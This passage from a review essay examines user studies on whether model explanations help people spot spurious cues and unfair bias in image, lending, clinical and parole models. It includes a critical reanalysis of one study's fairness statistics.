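| Concepts | 32% | 32% | 81% | 68% |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, the harder one to see, but also led more of them to suspect the irrelevant background. If we pool the two biased attributes and the two irrelevant ones, d′ is about 1.7 for the baseline and 1.8 for counterfactuals, so people separated real biases from false ones about equally well with either method.

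The false alarms occurred because the method for generating counterfactuals changed the background very slightly along with everything else. Twenty-one people mentioned noticing this, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

The result for concepts is strange because participants scored well below the 50% expected from random guessing. They found the concepts confusing, for example because highlighting an animal could refer to its colour, shape or posture, but confusion alone should produce accuracy close to 50%. The exact figure probably deserves less weight than the finding that these concepts did not help.

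The written answers also show that some errors came from how people reasoned. Many expected every picture to fit the rule, although the bias was only a tendency, so when they saw some blue Stretchies they inferred that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever display they had. A loan officer who did the same would dismiss the date format as soon as she saw one defaulted loan with an ordinary date.

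Even this study made detection easier than it is in practice. Participants had watched videos on how to discover relevant features, and the questions named colour and shape, so participants didn't have to think of these attributes themselves. Still, asking directly about each attribute is a better test of detection than asking for a recommendation. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of the lukewarm ratings in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from people who had spotted the cue.

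### Practitioners and clinicians

Participants in these experiments saw one kind of explanation and could not investigate further. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour with a richer tool. It offered heatmaps, error tables, notes on each species, and lists describing in words the features the model used most, and it let practitioners search for particular features.

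Balayn and colleagues had planted several faults in the model, which classified ten species of bird. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, but not every test picture did, so this cue caused visible errors. Hooded mergansers appeared with water in both the training and test pictures, so reliance on water caused no errors in testing. Other faults involved relevant but incomplete features. For example, the model had learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true only of the males.

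On average, the practitioners identified 3.5 faults and suitable corrections, and the best found seven. Five used the lists of features to quickly pick out suspicious ones, such as cactus or water. This is the most encouraging result for explanations so far, but the study had no control group, and the researchers took each participant through four specific failures after free exploration. The average also excludes three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two faults and did not want to look for bugs by examining features.

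Practitioners also misidentified faults. One decided after a few pictures that the model was biased by colour for most species, then treated further pictures as confirmation and stopped searching. Others assumed that heatmaps highlight good features when a prediction is correct and bad ones when it is incorrect. Trusting every feature highlighted in a correct prediction conceals cues like the water behind the mergansers. Practitioners generally did not consider that a correct prediction might rest on a bad feature until the researchers nudged them, although some came across examples by accident. Only two of the 18 asked how the tool computed its heatmaps.

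The cactus also raises the question of what counts as spurious. Balayn and colleagues admit that its relevance is ambiguous. Gila woodpeckers live among cacti, so a birdwatcher might reasonably treat a cactus as a clue.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model's advice. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, they showed clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Clinicians judged two cases without AI as a baseline. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions.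 Adding explanations to the biased predictions did not significantly reduce the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Since the clinicians' task was to diagnose patients, we don't know whether they failed to notice the cue or noticed it and trusted the prediction anyway.

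### Were the explanations just poor ones?

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested bad explanations. A heatmap is a poor way to show that a model relies on blur, because it can highlight a region but can't show what about the region matters. The concepts in Sixt and colleagues' study had the same weakness. If this reply is right, the experiments show only that we need better methods.

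There is some evidence that explanations help users find spurious cues. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a biased set of pictures of huskies and wolves. (In the classic version, the model treats snow in the background as a sign of a wolf.) Participants studied examples of the model's decisions and then predicted its output for new pictures. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the model was wrong on half of the test pictures, so participants could not do well just by naming the right animal. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad heatmaps each improved their predictions significantly compared with a baseline.

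*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents this work again, describes a control for the possibility that explanations help only by making people pay more attention. Some participants received uninformative explanations, and they became worse at predicting the model. The content of an explanation therefore matters, and a bad explanation can leave people less able to predict the model than no explanation would.

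It is hard to know in advance which explanations will be good. Saliency heatmaps were among the worst for the biased husky model and the best in a second task. In a third task, which involved understanding failures on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures, no method beat the baseline. Predicting a model's output is also a slightly different skill from detecting a bias. Someone might correctly guess that the model will call a particular husky a wolf without being able to say why or seeing anything wrong with it.

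The reply also doesn't cover all the failures. The counterfactuals in Sixt and colleagues' study came from a network that can run backwards, so they reflected the model's own calculations instead of an approximation, but they did not significantly outperform a grid of pictures. The explanations shown to clinicians correctly highlighted the irrelevant evidence. Better methods might do more for people who can't see the cue in an explanation than for people who see it and draw the wrong conclusion.

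### Assistants that describe a model's cues

Newer methods describe cues in words, which should at least remove the difficulty of interpreting heatmaps. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an assistant called SAIA, which uses a language model to investigate an image model much as a scientist might:

1. It proposes a cue, for example that the model recognises teddy bears better in educational settings.
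2. It generates or edits pictures to test the idea and records the model's scores.
3. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the cue and checks whether the scores differ as expected.
4. If they don't, it revises the conclusion and starts again. In the teddy bear example, the cue turned out to be a child interacting with the bear.

SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. It doesn't need to be told which cue to look for, so it addresses the problem that unwarned users failed to solve. It has found such cues in widely used models. CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An engineer could understand either finding without knowing anything about heatmaps.

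To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted cues, including colours, backgrounds, and the age or sex of a person in the picture. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three simpler automated methods. Another language model, used to judge which description was closer to the truth, chose SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong cues, a modest lead. On ten further models with two cues each, SAIA found both cues in 80% of cases if the model needed both at once, but in only 20% if either was enough, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first.

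SAIA was also less accurate when a planted cue contradicted a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations may cause confirmation bias, which Balayn and colleagues also saw in a practitioner. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models, so a version using a current model would probably do better. All 130 models in the test had a planted cue, so the results can't show how often SAIA would report a cue in a model without one, and a user who trusted its fluent descriptions could be badly misled.

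No people took part in that evaluation, but in *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) showed written reports to crowd workers. Their system generates pictures that a classifier assigns most strongly to a class, has a language model caption 50 of them, and turns the captions into a report on the classifier's biases. They trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced data and the other on data in which men were overrepresented in one age group and women in the other.

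Carnemolla and colleagues told the crowd workers about the biases in the data before the workers rated the reports. The workers rated the reports on the biased classifier 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5 for its two classes, and those on the balanced classifier 3.9 for both. These ratings show that the workers found the reports clear and consistent with what they already knew, but even Adebayo and colleagues' warned group had to do more than that.

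*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) also warns participants in its user study. The instructions explain spurious cues, give the example of wolves and snow, and ask people to mark concepts that look irrelevant. This is a sensible way to get help repairing a model, but it doesn't test whether people would look for spurious cues without being told about them. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) similarly criticizes automatic repair methods because they typically assume that someone has already identified the cue. It proposes a way to search for unknown cues inside a trained image model without labels for the bias.

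If such tools work, users will no longer have to find the cue themselves, but they will still have to judge whether it is a problem. Li and colleagues designed SAIA to report what a model relies on, not whether this is harmful. A reader told that a model recognises teachers by their classrooms might not realise that it could fail to recognise a teacher on a school trip. To measure how often users recognise such problems, researchers could give one group SAIA's reports and another group a grid of pictures like Sixt and colleagues'. They could include some models that do not rely on spurious cues, and tell neither group that anything might be wrong.

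## Whether users recognise unfair treatment of groups and act on it

Experiments with planted spurious cues usually test only whether people notice the cue. A bank whose model treats groups unfairly wants its loan officers to notice this and also to make fairer decisions than the model does. Experiments with unfair models have measured whether people recognise the bias, whether they trust the model less, and whether they decide more fairly.

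None of these outcomes guarantees another. A loan officer may know that the model gives women lower scores and still agree with each refusal, because the other reasons for refusing look sound. She may distrust the model and overrule it in the wrong cases. She may also make fairer decisions without noticing the bias, for example if she is lenient and approves most of the applicants the model refuses.

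### Recognising unfair predictions

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people notice racial bias. They trained two simple models on records of defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. One learned from the raw records and treated being African American as a sign of higher risk. For the other, they first adjusted the records to reduce the bias, and the weight on race fell from 0.177 to −0.036, close to no effect.

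They recruited 160 crowd workers and gave each of them six predictions from one of the models, with one of four styles of explanation:

- An influence explanation listed every feature and used plus and minus signs to show how much each value raised or lowered the risk.
- A demographic explanation gave the share of past defendants in each category who had reoffended, such as 40% of white and 55% of African American defendants.
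- A sensitivity explanation stated which changes to the defendant's features would have reversed the prediction.
- A case explanation reported how many past defendants had exactly the same features, and what share of them had reoffended.

Influence and demographic explanations are global, while sensitivity and case explanations are local. The raw-data model would have made the opposite prediction for two of the six defendants if their race had been different. Participants rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7.

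On average, people rated the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one, and race-dependent predictions as less fair than other predictions. Because the experiment included a model with little bias, this is reasonable evidence that people could tell the difference. Local explanations exposed the race-dependent predictions better than global ones. The sensitivity explanation seemed to do this best, which is unsurprising because it included an explicit statement that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white. These differences between styles were only marginally significant until Dodge and colleagues accounted for participants' prior attitudes.

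Participants' attitudes strongly affected their judgements of fairness. About a third considered it fair, or at least neutral, to use race in predicting crime. They did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one, and a sensitivity explanation that mentioned race did not bother them. They may well have noticed that the model used race and seen nothing wrong with it. People who generally trusted machine learning also reacted differently to the explanation styles, and global explanations made them more confident that a prediction was fair.

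People can rate a prediction as unfair without having detected a bias. Participants tended to rate predictions with case explanations as less fair whichever model they saw, partly because the evidence looked thin. One objected that the software had compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The race-dependent predictions were all close calls, with an average confidence of 52%, so their case explanations would have looked especially weak. Some participants may have rated these predictions as less fair for that reason, without thinking about race.

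### Understanding a biased model and trusting it less

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied how recognising a bias affects trust. They trained a model to recommend loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw its recommendations for seven scenarios. One scenario showed, side by side, a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

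The first study had 438 participants and compared five explanation tools, one of which, SHAP, has two kinds of chart. Each participant saw one display and answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was biased, and how far they trusted it. The average scores were:

| Display | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for each feature's contribution | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
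| SHAP waterfall | Contributions stacked up to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions along a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of how the output changes with each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule that fixes the prediction | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

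People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, although the correlation was modest (−0.28). Perceived bias seems to account for nearly all of it. One more point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each of those went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

> change in trust through perceived bias = 0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63 per point of comprehension

Once the analysis allowed for this route, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

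To test whether the relationship was causal, Kaufman and colleagues added explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus graphs, so that people no longer had to estimate how much each feature mattered. For the same biased model, this clearer explanation raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.

This alone doesn't show that people can detect bias, since a clearer display might make them more suspicious of any model. A second experiment kept the same display but replaced the model with one that approved women and men, and older and younger people, at similar rates. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44, so people responded to whether the model was fair.

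The response was small, however, especially for a model that approved men 17 times as often as women. If the scores followed a normal curve, which they did only roughly, someone who saw the biased model would report more bias than someone who saw the fair one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No group saw only the recommendations, so we can't say how much of the difference came from the explanations.

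The difference is small partly because some participants considered even the fair model discriminatory, simply because its inputs included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants in the surveys judged the model they saw to be discriminatory, whether it was fair or biased. The questions may have encouraged such answers. One asked whether the model "includes potentially discriminating factors", and a person could reasonably say yes after seeing "sex" in a list.

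Participants who thought that the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one, perceived less bias than others did, by 0.98 standard deviations. This is only a correlation, but it is about three times as large as the effect of making the model fair. A loan officer who thinks that the model would treat her well may be a poor judge of how it treats others.

In a final experiment, Kaufman and colleagues changed only the design of the display. One version showed additional graphs when participants moved the mouse over a feature, and the other was as simple as possible. With the more complicated version, people perceived less bias (by 0.27 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.20), although they understood it almost equally well. A bank could therefore increase its staff's trust in a biased model somewhat by making the display more complicated, without saying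 anything false about the model.

### Recognising a bias without correcting it

Lower trust is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Goyal and colleagues measured both recognition of unfairness and decisions in an experiment where 350 crowd workers acted as lenders. The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower a sex so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a university, including women's colleges for some of the women.

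For 119 participants, the model used the applicant's sex, and the profile showed it. For the other 231, the model used the applicant's university instead, and the profile showed that. Participants first rated on a five-point scale whether each of ten applicants would repay on time. The model had accepted two of the five women and three of the five men, for a demographic parity of 0.67. All participants saw the model's predictions, and some also saw attributions.

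Goyal and colleagues did not mention fairness until participants had finished these ten decisions, so this part of the experiment resembles the unwarned condition in the studies of spurious cues. They then asked participants how far they agreed that the model was fair across genders, and whether unfairness was one of their reasons for disagreeing with it. Compared with people who saw only predictions, people with attributions differed as follows:

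| Effect of attributions | Model used sex | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share who named unfairness as a reason to disagree | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
| Demographic parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |

When the model used sex directly, attributions made people much more likely to recognise that it was unfair. When it used the university, attributions made no significant difference, as we would expect from explanations that never mention sex.

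Surprisingly, attributions lowered the parity of decisions in both cases, because people who saw them accepted fewer women. Even those who could see the bias most clearly made less equal decisions, as a group, than people who saw no explanation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it. A lender who sees reasons for a refusal may agree with them instead of assessing the applicant herself.

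The participants' written comments support this. People without attributions relied on their own ideas about which universities were prestigious. People with attributions tended to accept the model's assessment, and some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". When the model used sex, many wrote that they had tried to ignore it. This did not always help the applicant, because other features usually counted against her. One participant agreed with a refusal because "the large amount of negatives aside from gender" still pointed to late payment.

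That participant may have been right about the particular applicant, since low parity doesn't make any one refusal wrong. Participants saw one applicant at a time, so, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, someone who wanted to accept more women would have struggled to decide which women most deserved acceptance.

The scoring may have exaggerated the contrast between recognition and action. Participants who mentioned gender when they judged a woman tended to predict that she would repay or to choose "neutral", and Goyal and colleagues counted neutral answers as agreement with the model. So a participant who discounted a woman's sex and was left unsure would have counted as refusing her if the model had refused her. The figures are also averages across groups, so we can't tell from them whether the people who recognised the bias were the ones who accepted fewer women.

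The choice of parity as the measure of fairness also matters. Women in this data set repaid less often because Goyal and colleagues had assigned the sexes that way to imitate a history of discrimination. Their estimate of which applicants would repay includes the same link with sex. Measured against that estimate, people with attributions were slightly more accurate, by 4 points when the model used sex and 2 points when it used the university. Someone who takes the repayment records at face value could say that attributions helped people follow a model that was right about women's average risk, while someone who thinks the records reflect past injustice will conclude that people were learning to repeat that injustice.

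All the models in the experiment were biased, so it cannot show how often participants would judge an unbiased model unfair, and the lower fairness ratings might partly reflect a dislike of any model whose explanation mentions sex. Attributions reduced how much participants corrected the model, but their decisions were still fairer on average than the model's in every condition.

Goyal and colleagues report that Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, also found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, this time about bids in rental housing markets. The effect continued even after participants lost access to the model and its explanations. If this happens in banks, an officer who has spent a year reading a biased model's reasons could still be biased in a later job where she has no model.

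People who become suspicious may also overrule the model in the wrong cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) found that explanations affected how fair people thought a model was, and that these perceptions were related to how often people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant features. These extra reversals were no more accurate than the others. In signal detection terms, highlighting gender lowered people's threshold for overruling the model without making them better at choosing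 when to do so.

### Telling users that a model is biased

If people can't work out from explanations that a model is biased, someone could tell them. After the first ten decisions, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that this failed the four-fifths test. Some participants whose model used the applicant's university also saw a chart showing how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others were told only that models can use proxies, such as postcode for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants, with or without attributions as before.

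The changes between the first ten decisions and the second were:

| Biased feature | Attributions? | What participants learned | Change in fairness rating | Change in parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | The bias | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| Sex | Yes | The bias | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| University | No | The bias | −0.21 (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| University | No | The bias and the link with university | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
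| University | Yes | The bias | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| University | Yes | The bias and the link with university | −0.66 | +0.16 |

(Here "n.s." means not statistically significant after a correction for the many comparisons.)

Disclosure worked best when people had attributions, the bias came through a proxy, and they were fully informed about the proxy's link to sex. These people became more aware of the unfairness and accepted 10 percentage points more women. Disclosure without attributions changed people's opinion of the model but not their decisions. Goyal and colleagues plausibly suggest that this was because participants knew the model disadvantaged graduates of women's colleges but couldn't see how much the college had counted in any particular refusal. One participant who had learned only about the bias suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the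 charts whether the prediction was discriminatory.

When the model used sex directly, participants who saw attributions already considered it unfair, so they learned little from disclosure. Their acceptance rate for women still rose significantly afterwards, by 8 percentage points, but the increase in parity varied too much to be significant.

Whether banks should provide both attributions and disclosure depends on how people given both compare with people given neither. People given attributions and full disclosure were more aware of the bias, but their parity was only 0.03 higher, which is not significant. Most of the improvement from disclosure came from reversing the harm done by the attributions. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for helping people notice a proxy bias, but don't consider it an effective way to make decisions fairer.

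Even the improvement after disclosure may not be entirely due to disclosure. All participants had just answered a question about fairness between genders, which could have made them more careful, and no group continued to the second set of applicants without learning about the bias. The question is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the groups without attributions answered it too and their parity hardly changed.

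Some people were not persuaded by any amount of information. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others struggled to remember which universities were women's colleges, which the bank could fix by marking them on the screen. People who initially trusted AI more made less equal decisions when they worked with attributions, but this effect was no longer significant after disclosure.

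Disclosure also can't replace detection, because someone must already have found the bias, probably through an audit. A bank that knows about the bias would normally do better to repair the model. Goyal and colleagues reply that this isn't always possible, for instance when the bank rents a model from another company and can't change it.

People who receive a disclosure also have to rely on it being true. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking participants to choose between two automated investors. One paid women and men the same return, and the other favoured one gender but paid more on average. For example, the fair investor might return 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants saw these figures but no explanation of how either investor worked.

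In one experiment, 209 people saw the figures as bar charts. Without a warning, they chose the fair investor 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the words "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" appeared above the biased investor. But when the same warning appeared above the fair investor, people chose it only 25.4% of the time, although the chart below showed equal returns for women and men. Many people evidently followed the warning without checking it against the figures. A bank that gives its staff an outdated or mistaken warning could therefore make their decisions less fair than no warning would.

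How the figures are presented may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. In a larger experiment with 1,326 participants, people chose the fair investor 49.8% of the time when they read the returns in words and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues think that numbers make it easier to compute the difference between the groups, while a bar chart draws attention to the highest bar. In a follow-up with 410 people, however, participants chose the fair investor slightly more often with bar charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). The follow-up used only two levels of bias, and Gaba and colleagues argue that the results are not comparable. Even so, it is too early to advise banks to replace their charts with text.

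This experiment also shows that people may recognise a bias and accept it because it benefits them. When participants invested for themselves and the biased investor favoured their own gender, only 17.3% of men and 26.1% of women chose the fair investor. When it favoured the other gender, 49.6% of men and 68.5% of women did. Some explained that they had picked whichever investor paid people like them the most. Participants who invested for a client of unknown gender were less influenced by which gender the bias favoured. A loan officer also decides for other people, so the results for clients are probably a better guide to what she would do.

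The size of the bias also affected participants' choices. In the follow-up, 58% chose the fair investor when the biased one paid 85% to one gender and 35% to the other, but only 26% did when it paid 65% and 55%. In both cases the biased investor paid 60% on average, against 50% for the fair one. Many participants seem to have weighed fairness against profit, so we can't tell from the share who chose the biased investor how many missed the bias.

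### Charts that report a model's bias

A bank could disclose its model's bias in the explanation itself, by adding a chart of the bias to every prediction. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested such charts with 48 people who decided whether to grant parole. Their "fairness explanation" was a bar chart that showed how strongly the AI was biased by ethnicity, in which direction, and how much each feature contributed. Every participant made decisions without AI, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus fairness explanations, in varying order.

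To keep the conditions comparable, Daish and colleagues simulated both the recommendations and the explanations. They matched the parole candidates so that women and men, and Black and white candidates, had the same criminal histories and reoffended equally often. The AI recommended parole for half of each group and was right half the time. A random number generator produced the charts, half of which reported high bias and half low bias. Because there was no real bias to detect, the experiment shows only how people respond to a chart that reports bias.

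After watching a video on how to read the charts, people correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. With the charts, they followed the AI's recommendations almost as often (56.6%) as without them (58.9%) and found the system harder to use.

Nevertheless, Daish and colleagues report that fairness explanations made decisions fairer. Their main evidence is the gap in accuracy between groups. For gender, they calculated the absolute difference between each participant's percentage of correct decisions about women and about men. The average gap was 24.5 percentage points without AI, 17.2 with recommendations, and 11.0 with fairness explanations. The gaps between ethnic groups shrank similarly, from 26.6 to 16.7 to 11.1.

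But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with fairness explanations. A gap of this kind shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased. One more correct decision about a man creates a gap of 25 percentage points when there are four women and four men, but only about 6 when there are sixteen of each.

We can calculate how large the gaps would be if people were equally accurate for both sexes and differed only by chance. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. If each decision has a 60% chance of being correct, independently of the others, then roughly

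> average gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ number of cases per sex)

The exact values, next to the reported ones, are:

| Condition | Decisions | Cases per sex | Gap expected from chance alone | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 4 | 26.7 points | 24.5 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 8 | 19.2 points | 17.2 points |
| Recommendations and fairness explanations | 32 | 16 | 13.7 points | 11.0 points |

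Chance alone would therefore produce a decline very similar to the one Daish and colleagues observed. The reported gaps are slightly smaller than chance predicts, probably because decisions were not fully independent. For instance, someone who refused everybody parole would be right about exactly half of the women and half of the men, and so would have no gap.

The calculation also explains why the gap between the sexes shrank about as much as the gap between ethnic groups, even though the charts showed only ethnic bias. If the charts had caused the improvement, we would expect the ethnic gap to have shrunk more than the gap between the sexes.

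Daish and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment. They found that the different numbers of decisions did not cause significant variability. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because with 48 participants, a fall from 26.7 to 13.7 points would usually be statistically significant even if the explanations had no effect.

They also found that participants' parole refusals became more accurate. The percentage of a participant's refusals that involved people who had reoffended rose from an average of 45% without AI to 63% with fairness explanations. This too may reflect the small number of decisions. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so a group that makes the right decision 60% of the time must be right in at least 55% of its combined refusals. The average across participants could be 45% only because some refused very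 few people, which makes their percentages erratic.

The charts may still have had an effect. The existing data could provide a fairer test, because the 32 decisions with fairness explanations contain every combination of sex, ethnicity and reoffending four times. Daish and colleagues could divide them into four balanced sets of eight, calculate the gap within each set, and compare the average gap with the gap for the eight decisions made without AI.

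## How wrong predictions spotted by users could reveal a pattern of bias

Users might find a bias without an audit by noticing that a model keeps getting the same sort of case wrong. Löfström and colleagues envisioned users moving from spotting errors to identifying general patterns in this way.

Consider again the model that looks at income over the past three months and therefore refuses hotel workers who apply in winter. A loan officer might discover the problem like this:

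1. She notices that a refusal is wrong, because she knows that this waitress repaid her last loan early.
2. She works out why. The attribution gives low recent income as the main reason, and she knows that the hotel closes in November.
3. She looks for other applicants with similar explanations and finds that several work in hotels.
4. She checks how often the model is right about hotel workers, and how often it is wrong about everyone else.
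5. She concludes that the model errs more often on hotel workers, for no good reason.

An explanation is most useful in the middle of this process, where it suggests a cause and gives her something to search for. She usually can't learn from it that the refusal was wrong, and she still has to count the cases herself.

### Noticing an error

To recognise an error, the officer needs either to know something the model missed or to see how the loan turns out. She sees outcomes only for approved loans, because refused loans leave no repayment record. If she looks for patterns among the errors she knows about, she will mostly learn which groups the model treats too leniently. The bias against hotel workers consists of wrongful refusals, so it would hardly appear among those errors.

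The user has to rely on her own knowledge. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, worked with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i on tools for auditing AI. They give the example of a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook, in which Hawaiians welcomed him at first and tensions grew later. The answer left out that he tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. A reader who didn't know this history would not notice these omissions.

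Even people looking for faults may miss one in a system that usually works. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine for Wikipedia articles. Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with a crude keyword method, which gave poor results, and then with a neural network, which gave sensible ones. Later they used the neural network to search for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of one article, a biography of Helen Keaney, which moved it from 17th place into the top five.

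Participants saw only five results, yet at first they accepted all of them. They became suspicious after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues attribute this initial acceptance to the trust that the neural network had earned. That is plausible, but every participant had seen its good results beforehand, so we can't tell how much of the acceptance came from trust and how much from inattention. The display for this search showed no reasons for the ranking. An explanation that highlighted the word "relevant" might have exposed the tampering, but nobody tested this.

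Explanations can also make errors harder to notice. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, lenders often accepted a refusal after reading the explanation for it.

### Why an error is weak evidence of bias

All models make mistakes, and most mistakes have nothing to do with bias. Suppose one lending model in ten is biased against hotel workers and is wrong about 20% of them, while the other nine are wrong about 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone else. A biased model is then twice as likely to be wrong about any given hotel worker, so one such error doubles the odds that the bank's model is biased from 1:9 to 2:9, raising the probability from 10% to 18%.

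If the officer knows of four such errors and considers nothing else, the odds double four times, to 16:9, or 64%. But suppose the model was right about 16 other hotel workers. Each correct decision counts slightly in the model's favour, because a biased model gets 80% of hotel workers right and an unbiased one 90%:

> odds of bias = (1 ÷ 9) × 2⁴ × (0.8 ÷ 0.9)¹⁶ ≈ 0.27

The probability that the model is biased is only 21%, even though four errors in twenty is exactly the rate we would expect from a biased model. An officer who remembers the errors and forgets the correct decisions will be far too confident that she has found bias.

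A biased prediction can also be right. The model might refuse a hotel worker a loan because of her low winter income when she would have defaulted because of gambling debts. The same faulty rule produced this refusal, but a search through the model's errors would miss it. If the labels are prejudiced, there may be no errors to find. Explanations have an advantage here because they can show the same bad reason behind right and wrong predictions. But the officer has to read explanations of predictions that look fine, which the practitioners studied by Balayn and colleagues seldom did without being prompted.

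### Working out why a prediction is wrong

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, propose a test of whether explanations help people diagnose a model's errors. Participants would see an overview of the training data and a series of the model's errors. They would say whether the cause was incorrect data, biased data or bad inference, or suggest a remedy, such as adding training examples of unusual cases. They would also judge what the person being assessed would have to change to get a better result. Having to reduce her debts would be reasonable, but having to change her race would indicate bias. A control group would see the training data but no explanations.

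Davis and colleagues describe the design without reporting an experiment. It usefully includes errors that do not come from biased data, so participants who blamed bias for everything would do badly. But it tests only the diagnosis, because participants know that every prediction they see is wrong and don't have to notice any errors. Without correct predictions, they also can't judge whether the errors cluster. For a related test, in which people describe a model that relies on accidental features such as the rails in pictures of trains, Davis and colleagues point out that a control group without explanations would need to see many correct and incorrect classifications. A test of the whole inference from errors to bias would need both too.

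The bank example shows why diagnosis is hard, since several faults could lead the model to refuse the waitress. A clerk may have left a zero off her income. The training data may contain hardly any seasonal workers. Or the data may include many seasonal workers and their annual income, but the model may give annual income too little weight. The attribution could look the same in each case, with low recent income as the main reason. To find out which fault is responsible, the officer would need to see the waitress's payslips, a description of the training data and the model's decisions about similar people.

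Rezk and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty. They noticed that the neural network's "famous doctors" were mostly men and mostly European. The facilitators had already shown them a similar imbalance in a search for "chemist", which may have prompted them to notice this one. They then wanted to know whether the collection of articles or the ranking method was at fault. In one task, the researchers gave them a display with more information, such as each article's country, plus filters and a button that balanced the results automatically. These features helped people see patterns but not trace them to a cause. One participant compared filtering the results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

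People who build models also want to know what causes a bias. For *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), Law, Du and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners at a large technology company. Nine thought a tool that could automatically trace biases back to the training data would be useful. Some wanted this to help them repair the model, and two wanted it to help them explain the model's poor performance to others.

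### Generalising from a few explanations

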